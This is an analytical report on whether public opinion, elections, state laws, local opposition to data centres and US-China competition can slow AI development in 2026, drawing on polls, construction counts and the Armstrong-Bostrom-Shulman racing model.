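The results are compatible, since voters in the exit poll could call every issue a major factor. Even so, data centres rated well below other concerns. Roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). AI was therefore a low priority for voters, even after a summer of alarming incidents.

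The single-choice polls may slightly understate AI's influence on voters. Reason argues that voters object to data centres mainly because they could raise electricity prices, so some of the people who named the cost of living may also have been thinking of AI. But someone annoyed by an electricity bill may have no opinion on how fast AI should advance. None of these questions separated data centres from AI research, and an exit poll that did might have found even less interest in AI research.

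Voters can want a law without basing their vote on it. When Buchanan's firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of respondents said AI would do society more harm than good. Legislators could conclude that regulating AI would be popular, but that not regulating it would lose them few votes.

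### Did voters punish the industry?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms, and several reporters saw the result partly as a judgement on AI. Chow (2026) wrote in TIME's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres had helped Democrats win. In Politico's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) called the victory a warning to politicians who side with the industry. They pointed to Texas and Ohio, where Democrats who had campaigned on unease about data centres defeated Republican incumbents. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which all have many data centres, elected Democratic governors with hard-line positions on the centres. Local voters also restricted data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

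The best statistical support for this reading is a survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, a Talking Points Memo article by the researchers who ran the survey, reports that 48 per cent of people who opposed data centres intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 per cent for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

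Lenz's work suggests another explanation for this link. Trump had loudly praised data centres, so people who had come to dislike him might have turned against data centres as a result. Controlling for party only partly solves this problem, because Republicans who are disappointed in Trump are still recorded as Republicans. To tell whether views of Trump or of data centres changed first, researchers would have needed to interview the same people before and after data centres became a political issue.

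Democrats also benefited from Trump's unpopularity. Only 38 per cent of voters approved of him in the early exit polls. Most voters thought his tariffs had hurt the economy and that military action against Iran had been a mistake, and CBS News (2026) concluded that the election was clearly a referendum on him. Democrats gained seven Senate seats, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). A swing that large would have carried many Democratic candidates to victory whatever they said about AI.

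Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than other Democrats, which does not support the idea that campaigning on AI won the party extra seats. The magazine suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which made it hard for a Democrat to stand out. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to try the subject. Nobody appears to have tested either explanation, so the advertising data do not prove that the message failed.

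The super PACs' results allow a cruder comparison, because each network backed candidates in both parties. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans lost regardless of which network supported them. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat backed by Leading the Future, kept his seat. Party seems to have mattered more than which network backed a candidate. This evidence fits Cato's answer of "maybe" to whether AI affected the vote better than it fits the claim that voters punished the industry, although Cato has its own reasons to play down demand for regulation.

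Public opinion had a clearer effect on politicians before the elections. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. He still lost the election. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting the Republican Byron Donalds for governor, and he then supported the kind of state AI regulation its funders oppose. Worrying that an issue might decide an election is enough to make candidates change their positions, even without proof that it will.

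### What came before each law

The state laws that deal most directly with powerful AI came before the elections and the incidents of 2026. California is the most informative case because two bills by the same author had different outcomes. In 2024 Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut a model down, and would have exposed them to lawsuits if they failed. Polls found majorities in favour, including polls by the AI Policy Institute, which supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

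A year later Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It leaves out the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and broader liability. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. A surge in public worry cannot explain the different outcome, because worry was at a low point in Gallup's surveys in 2025. The bill's content had changed, and so had the attitude of at least one major company.

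New York followed a similar path. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had expressed support. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In both states public support probably helped by making it politically safe for legislators to take up the subject, but the companies had more say over how strict the laws would be.

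Laws about identifiable victims have passed more easily. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including fakes made with AI. It followed cases of teenagers using AI to make fake nude pictures of classmates. Large technology companies supported it, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it. California enacted a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, after parents blamed chatbots for their children's suicides. Illinois had already restricted employers' discriminatory use of AI when it banned AI systems from providing therapy in August 2025.

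The attack on Hugging Face was a much larger incident, but it had led to no binding federal law by the midterms. One reason may be that its victims were companies, whose troubles move people less than a child's death. A more important reason is that Trump opposed such a law, while he had welcomed the Take It Down Act. Mandatory safety standards, the first choice of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey, therefore remained the clearest case of a popular measure that failed.

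It is hard to find an AI law that public pressure alone produced. The closest example is Abbott's promise to stop issuing permits, which was an executive decision about buildings. The promise was partly for show, since the advocacy group Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some permits afterward.

The new Congress will include Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's broad AI law, but they will face the same obstacles. A federal law needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. These requirements favor the status quo and have blocked both federal rules for AI companies and preemption of state laws, so the Cato Institute expects state legislatures to remain more active than Congress. More than 1,000 AI-related bills came before state legislatures in the last two sessions.

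The laws that California and New York have passed mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing. Neither law requires a developer to prove that a model is safe before building a more capable one, and a company can comply with both while training its next model as fast as it likes. Disclosure could still slow AI indirectly, for example if a report of a serious incident alarmed customers or gave legislators grounds for a stricter rule.

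## Can local opposition to data centres slow AI?

A county can stop a company from building the data centre it needs, even where state AI laws do not slow the company down. A large model needs vast numbers of chips, which need a building, cooling and about as much electricity as a city. The builder needs suitably zoned land, environmental permits and usually a grid connection, and local or state officials can often refuse at least one of these. They can do so without deciding whether AI is dangerous, so opposing data centres is the most direct way for a wary public to affect the pace of AI development.

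Frontier developers are especially exposed to local opposition because they rely on a few enormous sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a database that uses satellite images and permits to track campuses for companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The largest are designed to draw at least a gigawatt, about a tenth of New York City's peak demand. The tracked campuses take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, so refusing permission for a campus in 2026 would mostly affect models planned for training in 2027 or later.

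### Opposition grew while opinions of AI stayed the same

In February and March 2026, 49 per cent of 1,330 adult citizens surveyed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center opposed new data centres in their area, 21 per cent supported them and 30 per cent were neutral. By June and July, opposition had risen to 61 per cent and support had fallen to 14 per cent (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026). This was the largest change on any AI question in these surveys. Over the same months, the share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42 to 39 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

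Measured opposition depends on how the question is asked. In March, 65 per cent of Quinnipiac University's respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community, 16 points more than in Annenberg's survey that spring. Quinnipiac mentioned AI in its question, while Annenberg asked about data centres in general and let people say they neither supported nor opposed them. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* reports slightly more support than opposition, 36 per cent to 32, with the rest unsure. The 12-point rise in opposition that Annenberg found is better evidence than the level in any single survey, because Annenberg repeated its survey with a similar sample.

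### What the bans and pauses do

More than half of the 41 data-centre measures on the November ballot, all but one of which went against the industry, began as citizen initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so the link between attitudes and rules is unusually easy to trace here. But the same article claims that voters in nine states either banned construction or halted all planned facilities, which is wrong for many of the measures. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a wider range of rules:

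- Power caps were the most common kind, particularly in the Midwest. They typically bar data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, a fortieth of a gigawatt, so an ordinary data centre can still go ahead while a campus for frontier AI cannot.
- Temporary moratoria stop approvals for a fixed period, such as 180 days, while officials write new rules.
- Consent requirements give residents a vote or another formal say on large projects.
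- Other measures restrict the use of farmland or open land, or the tax incentives a town may offer.

Outright bans were rarer. Despite its headline, The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts at least six localities that voted for one. In Ohio, 76 per cent of voters in Urbana and 77 per cent in Hubbard chose a ban, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it.

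The Cato Institute counts 21 successful measures in Ohio, about half of the 40 nationwide, so the total does not show that voters across the country closed their towns to data centres. Many of the measures may also come too late to affect projects already under way, because state law often protects developers that have their approvals.

States can stop far more capacity at once. Governor Abbott paused data centre permits in Texas on 3 August with an order to two state agencies. The pause was to last until an audit had checked whether new data centres met the state's requirements (Egan, *Texas Governor Pauses New Data Centers, Mirroring Growing U.S. Skepticism*). As a result of the order, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, stopped approving large new connections in August, and the state's environmental regulator stopped issuing permits in September, which also affected data centres that planned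 to generate their own power (Rystad Energy, *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline*, 2026).

The environmental regulator resumed its reviews on 17 November, two weeks after the election, while ERCOT's pause continued. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium from 19 January until the legislature passes protections. New York has also paused permits for large data centres. Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to Particle News' *States Weigh Pauses and Protections*.

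### Projects stopped and projects started

Nobody keeps an official national count of the projects that opposition has stopped, and the private counts measure different things. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) draws on a continuous survey of public officials, regulatory filings and local media, and counts only cancellations that followed sustained local opposition. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports Relae's count of projects that community opposition stopped. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) also includes projects that opposition delayed. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the following quarter.

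The best count of data centre construction is Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time*. Cleanview's analysts check new satellite images every month and record a start when foundations and steel appear, so the count excludes projects that have only been announced.

| Count | Period in 2026 | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | 75 projects, $130 billion |
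| Tom's Hardware | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| McLaren | July–September | Stopped | 16 projects, $64 billion |
| Heatmap News | July–September | Cancelled | about $130 billion |
| Cleanview | April–June | Construction started | 96 buildings, 11.7 GW |
| Cleanview | July–September | Construction started | 65 buildings, 8.4 GW |

Heatmap's total for the third quarter is twice Relae's, so both figures are rough. Even Heatmap's may be too low, because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment. Relae's count gives a better idea of why projects were stopped. Local governments formally refused seven of its 16 projects and blocked four with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five, some of which might have failed for financial reasons anyway.

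More cancellations don't necessarily mean that opponents are winning more often. Miquel Vila, who writes Data Center Watch's reports, acknowledges in Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) that a building boom leads to more disputes simply because there are more projects. Opponents also sometimes lose after winning a vote. Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) reports that construction began on a $16 billion data centre weeks after Saline, Michigan, voted against it.

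Losses are mostly reported in dollars and construction in gigawatts, but a rough comparison suggests that cancellations equal about a quarter of new construction. Cleanview estimates that the data centres started in 2026 will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip, while Heatmap's figure for cancellations in the first nine months of that year is $260 billion. The ratio was similar in 2025. Opposition cancelled at least 4.7 GW that year, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026), and Cleanview's data imply that developers started about 19 GW in the 12 months to October 2025.

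A quarter probably overstates the loss, since developers announce far more than they build. Rystad expects only 121 of the 300 GW announced for 2027–2030 to open in those years. If the cancelled projects had the same 40 per cent chance of opening on time, the loss in 2026 was closer to a tenth of what developers started. This is only illustrative, because the projects that residents fight may be more likely to be built than the average announced project.

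Construction starts fell by 28 per cent between the second and third quarters, while cancellations were rising, but opposition probably explains little of the fall. Developers who were refused zoning in August would seldom have been ready to start building in September, and the Texas permit pause had only just begun. Starts recovered to 4.6 GW in October, the second-highest monthly total on record. By then 58 GW was under construction, compared with 65 GW already operating.

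The statewide pauses also look small compared with the expected growth in capacity. Rystad forecasts that a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW. If pauses continued for another year, the country would have about 170 GW at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW. That 7 GW difference equals three to four months of construction at the rate Rystad expects by then, and most of the delayed capacity would still open by the end of 2030. But the forecast leaves out projects that developers have already cancelled, so it estimates the effect of pauses rather than of opposition as a whole.

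### Electricity bills or fear of AI?

Most opponents give reasons that would apply to any large industrial building. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72 per cent of opponents cited electricity costs and 64 per cent cited water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). Residents also complain about noise and the loss of land. A professor at Ohio Northern University says in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) that worries about bills and the grid were equally common in Ohio's cities, suburbs and farming areas.

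Annenberg's summer survey supports this explanation. Only 29 per cent of frequent AI users expected the technology to harm the country, compared with 54 per cent of people who had not used it in the past month. Yet 60 per cent of frequent users opposed having a data centre near them, almost as many as the 64 per cent of non-users who did. If fear of AI were driving the opposition, frequent users should have been much less opposed.

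Navigator's results suggest that opinions of AI still play some part. Among people with a favourable view of AI, 52 per cent supported a local data centre and 21 per cent opposed it, a far wider margin than among the public as a whole. The two findings are compatible, since people can use AI often without liking it. People who dislike AI also have less reason to accept higher electricity bills for it. But opposition rose between spring and summer while views of AI barely changed, so the rise probably came from local concerns.

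Opponents' motives matter because a company can meet local concerns without changing its AI. For contracts signed from January, Virginia will require large customers to commit to buying power for 14 years and to put up as much as $1.5 million of collateral per megawatt. Meta has agreed to pay for 7 GW of power for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, and the utility claims that this will save other customers $20 billion over 20 years. Rystad notes that most of the winning candidates for governor wanted to make data centres pay their grid costs rather than block their construction. If residents get that, construction can go ahead, but cheaper electricity would not reassure someone who fears that people will lose control of AI.

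Rules about data centres also apply whether or not the computing inside involves dangerous AI. A 25-megawatt cap treats a data centre that stores films the same as one that trains a model able to design pathogens, and it has no exemption for developers who pass a safety test. The cap most affects the huge campuses that frontier developers want to build, but it doesn't apply to the ones they already have. National Law Review reports early signs that approved sites are becoming more valuable, which would favour the companies that own or rent them over newcomers.

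*The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) presents local pauses on data centre construction as the AI moratorium that matters. Towns or counties in at least 14 states had adopted one by December 2025. Ruddock mainly describes harms to water supplies, roads and power systems, and a pause is a sensible response to those. But it restrains dangerous AI only if it happens to block a site that a frontier developer needed.

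Local opposition to data centres can slow AI. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline intended to supply a 2.45 GW power plant for one of OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate sites (Cleanview, 2026). But in October alone, work began on a 720 MW building for Anthropic in West Virginia and a 461 MW one for OpenAI and Oracle in Michigan.

### Where the construction goes

A company whose project is refused may build it somewhere else, most easily in the same country, where it can keep its suppliers and customers. Atlanta has overtaken Northern Virginia, long the centre of the American industry, in the amount of data-centre construction under way, according to a survey by the property firm CBRE, reported in Vincent (2026). Opposition in Virginia may have contributed, but so may the supply of land and power, and Georgia has its own protests.

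Europe's restrictions on data centres seem to have changed where companies built without preventing overall growth. Amsterdam stopped approving new data centres for a year in 2019, and Ireland's grid operator largely stopped connecting new ones around Dublin from 2022. The Nordic countries' share of European demand rose from less than a tenth in 2024 to 49 per cent by 2026, according to TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026). The share of the five older hubs, which include Amsterdam and Dublin, shrank to 23 per cent. The restrictions were not the only cause of this shift, because cheap electricity and a cool climate also attract builders to the Nordic countries. By the third quarter of 2026, companies had already leased more capacity in Europe than in all of 2025, according to InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026).

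Evidence that American opposition is driving construction abroad is much weaker. The Cato Institute cites Google, which it says announced a $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia, but does not identify any American project that Google cancelled or reduced because of opposition. Google announced its first Malaysian data centre in 2024, before most of the American backlash, and it has customers in the region. The expansion would count as displacement only if Google had planned to put that capacity in the United States.

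The regional totals don't show companies leaving North America either. Companies leased a record 13.5 GW there in the third quarter, compared with 3.4 GW in Asia and the Pacific. North America grew more slowly in percentage terms than any other region, but from a much larger base.

Whether local refusals slow AI overall depends on what most limits construction. Each refusal reduces total capacity if approved sites are the main limit. But if the main limit is equipment, a company that loses one site can send its equipment to another, and total capacity hardly changes. Builders wait 40 to 60 weeks or more for some electrical equipment, according to Construction Dive (2026). Evidence of a net slowdown would include chips and transformers sitting unused for lack of a site, and a lasting fall in construction starts across all regions while demand stayed high. Researchers could also check whether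 the developer of each cancelled project built the same capacity elsewhere, and how much later.

Data centre delays alone would not show that local opposition is slowing AI, because they have other causes. In February, the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that up to half of the data centres due worldwide in 2026 could be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists power constraints, equipment shortages and opposition among the causes. SemiAnalysis, which sells competing data, objects that Sightline greatly undercounted American construction. Rystad expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the capacity it forecasts for 2027–28 past its planned year, far more than the pauses on new data centres will delay.

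Even a shortage of data centres might not slow the development of the most advanced models. Companies use the same kinds of chips to train new models and to answer customers' questions, so a developer that ran short of computing capacity could limit customers' use and keep training.

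## Does competition defeat restraint whatever people want?

A company that loses a site in one county can often build in another, and Vernor Vinge thought restraint by whole countries would fail in much the same way. In a 1993 essay, he argued that progress towards a singularity would continue even if every government understood the danger and was "in deadly fear of it". If he was right, attitudes may affect who builds the most powerful machines and how soon, but they won't prevent someone from building them.

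### Vinge's argument

Vinge's reasoning is very short. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a ban only hands the advance to someone else. This depends on at least four premises:

1. Machines that improve themselves are technically possible.
2. Each step towards them benefits whoever takes it.
3. At least one capable government or company will value that benefit more than it fears the danger.
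4. Those who would rather hold back cannot make the others do so.

All four are empirical claims, although Vinge treated the last three almost as facts of human nature. He was more doubtful about the first. Some researchers in 1992 suspected that single neurons compute far more than their colleagues believed. If they were right, the computers of the day were as much as ten billion times less powerful than a brain, and Vinge wrote that hardware might then stop improving before machines could design their successors.

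The last step may not benefit the machine's owner. Vinge argues in the same essay that people could neither confine a superhuman machine nor use it as a tool. A government that agreed would have no competitive reason to build one, because it would gain nothing from a machine it could not control. His best defence is that nobody knows in advance which step is the last. Each earlier system is useful, so a country that stops early gives up benefits to avoid a danger that may be several generations of machines away. The argument is weaker if researchers can recognise dangerous systems before they finish building them.

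Whether a rival will go ahead depends on how many rivals there are and what they can do to one another. Frontier AI needs advanced chips, which gives the United States some power to slow Chinese developers. On 16 November 2026, it further restricted China's access to these chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind". If so, American developers could slow down somewhat and still lead. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough in AI to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

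Even if all four premises hold, Vinge adds that people are free to set the initial conditions, which could make the outcome less harmful.

### A race between two teams

Vinge also thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model around this trade-off. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five quantities:

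- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
- *µ* measures how much capability matters. When it is large, a team gains relatively little by cutting corners.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, it does not care who succeeds. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

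The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't change that probability. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose there are two completely hostile teams (*e* = 1), *µ* is 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning without a disaster. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9 and the other doesn't, the first team's chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent, and its chance of winning without a disaster rises to about 54 per cent. Both teams therefore have a reason to cut safety.

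The two teams stop at a safety level of 0.5. The chance of disaster is now 50 per cent, and each team's chance of success has fallen to 25 per cent. Neither can do better by moving alone, since its chance of success would fall to 23.8 per cent at 0.4 and 24.3 per cent at 0.6. Both would have been better off if both had kept complete safety.

With half as much enmity, neither team has an incentive to cut safety. If both choose complete safety, each is equally likely to succeed, which it values at 1, or to see its rival succeed, which it values at 0.5, so its average payoff is 0.75. If one team cut its safety to 0.9, its average payoff would fall to about 0.74. In general, teams without information choose a safety level of *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), or complete safety if that is 1 or more.

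Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose *e* is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. The leader can keep a safety level of 0.4, because the rival would have to drop to 0.2 to overtake it. The rival would then have a 20 per cent chance of success, which is worth no more to it than a 40 per cent chance that the leader succeeds, an outcome it values half as much as its own success. With a smaller lead, the leader has to lower its safety level to stay ahead.

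| What the two teams know (*µ* = 1) | Chance of disaster, *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' | 67% | 42% |

Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. It is 80 per cent for five hostile teams that don't know any team's capability, even their own. If capability matters twice as much (*µ* = 2), the three figures for two hostile teams fall to 0, 33 and 42 per cent. These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured enmity between AI developers or knows how much a given precaution slows development.

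### Where attitudes enter the model

Enmity is an attitude, so what people want affects this race. If American politicians persuade developers that a Chinese success would be as bad as a catastrophe, enmity rises and the developers have more reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams.

The model cannot test Vinge's claim that somebody will always go ahead, because the claim is built into it. In the model, no team can decline to race and no government can intervene. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, a reader proposed adding a government regulator. One objection in the discussion was that an AI may need to be safe in some respects to work at all, which would weaken the trade-off between safety and speed.

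In the example of two hostile teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, a law could require both to meet a safety level of at least 0.8. Both would then choose exactly 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50 to 20 per cent. A law that binds only one team achieves much of the same reduction. The other team knows its opponent is now slower, so it has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. Its best choice is a safety level of about 0.69, which brings the chance of disaster to about 27 per cent. The regulated team wins 39 per cent of the time instead of 50, but its chance of winning *safely* rises from 25 to 31 per cent.

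This counts against the common claim that one country's restraint is pointless unless its rivals join in. But the result depends on the unregulated team fearing a disaster as much as its opponent does. Rivals' beliefs about the danger can therefore matter as much as their hostility. A team that did not believe in the danger would take no precautions, beat the regulated team 98 per cent of the time and cause a disaster whenever it won.

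### What people say when a question mentions China

Most Americans want to stay ahead of China on AI, but they would not give up safety rules to do so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a 16–18 September YouGov survey of 2,051 adults. Respondents generally wanted AI slowed but not stopped, and most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China.

The two wishes are compatible if China also slows down, or if the American lead is large enough for developers to give up part of it. They conflict if the United States slows down alone while its lead is narrow.

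A 2025 survey found the same combination. Gallup ran it with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation that wants the country to win its technological competition with China. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep safety and data-security rules even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent wanted AI developed as fast as possible. It also reports that 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since the 80 and 79 per cent add up to 159, at least 59 per cent gave both answers. However, the question about rules and speed did not mention a rival, so some people may not have considered who would benefit from an American delay.

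Caution also wins when a question makes people choose between it and leadership:

- In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,040 Americans to choose between a "careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. According to TIME, 75 per cent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans chose the careful approach.
- In December 2025, about eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*).
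- In April 2026, most voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026).

The 2024 question was an imperfect test because it described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Someone worried mainly about China could have chosen it for that reason. The April 2026 question is more informative because it included the possible downsides of the stricter rules.

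Many people may want an American lead as a means of restraint. In the 2024 poll, half of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to enforce safety restrictions and tests that would stop every country from building a powerful AI system. Only 23 per cent wanted it to build such systems as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. In Gallup's survey, only 14 per cent wanted the country to develop AI independently, while 42 per cent wanted it to work with a broad coalition of allies.

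The public does not share the government's confidence that America is ahead. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, three times as many respondents named China as the more advanced country in AI as named the United States, though many were unsure. In the same survey, 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead, and 22 per cent thought it not too important or not important at all.

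Mentioning a Chinese lead increases support for speed. The conservative polling group America's New Majority Project asked people about AI policy, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and then asked again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, but only to 33 per cent. The same people answered twice, so some may have changed their answer just because the pollster seemed to expect it. A randomised experiment, in which only half the respondents read about China, would give a better estimate of the effect.

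### Does talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talking about AI as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. People who think they are in a race have less patience for debate about risks and are quicker to see foreign researchers as enemies. Such talk may also start a real race, in which developers neglect safety and governments come closer to conflict. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted officials and researchers to present AI as a shared project instead.

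After American companies and officials began to speak of a race with China to build AGI, Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was pursuing AGI to gain a decisive advantage, and that American claims about a race could become self-fulfilling. The Western response to Japan's Fifth Generation project is a partial precedent.

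President Trump and his officials have continued to describe AI as a contest. Trump said in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Bessent said that the United States must stay ahead and called Chinese models dangerous, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). Such statements could increase hostility on both sides, because Chinese officials hear them too.

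Bessent would reply to such worries that the danger comes from falling behind. He blames AI-based cyberattacks on Chinese models and thinks the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has also tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. These concerns would remain even if China had no interest in AGI and American politicians never mentioned a race.

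Both sides of this argument could be right, and the dispute over chips shows why they are hard to separate. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own. An American official could see this as proof that China is racing, while a Chinese official could say that American restrictions left the country no choice. Each government's precautions then give the other a reason to take more, regardless of what anyone says publicly.

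To show that rhetoric has an effect of its own, researchers would need to find Chinese decisions that followed American statements and were not simply responses to export controls. The 2018 paper was a conceptual argument and offered no such evidence. The 2025 paper's assessment of Chinese intentions may also be out of date, since governments can change their plans quickly.

The need to stay ahead of foreign rivals does not always justify moving faster. An American developer with a six-month lead over them could spend two months on safety work and remain ahead. It might still refuse, because American companies are often only a few months apart. Better relations with China would not remove this domestic pressure.

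### Can the United States and China agree on limits?

The United States and China have been discussing AI risks since September 2026, but nothing they have announced would limit how fast either develops the technology. At a summit in Washington that month, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' almost identical accounts, in which the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI".

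Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round of the dialogue in September. The governments scheduled the next round for 27 November, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

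The incident channel is the most concrete part of the plan. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that it would probably cover events such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on when to alert each other. In mid-November the governments' public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

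Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control.

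The next day Bessent announced a more specific understanding that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. China's account of the meeting does not mention limits on military systems, according to a Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same report notes that President Biden and Xi made a similar but narrower commitment about nuclear weapons in 2024. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

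The two governments have so far chosen subjects on which they can agree while giving up little. Neither gains from an accidental cyberattack or a war caused by a machine error, and Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". A limit on training more capable models would be much harder to agree on, because each side would give up a possible advantage and would need to know that the other was not training in secret.

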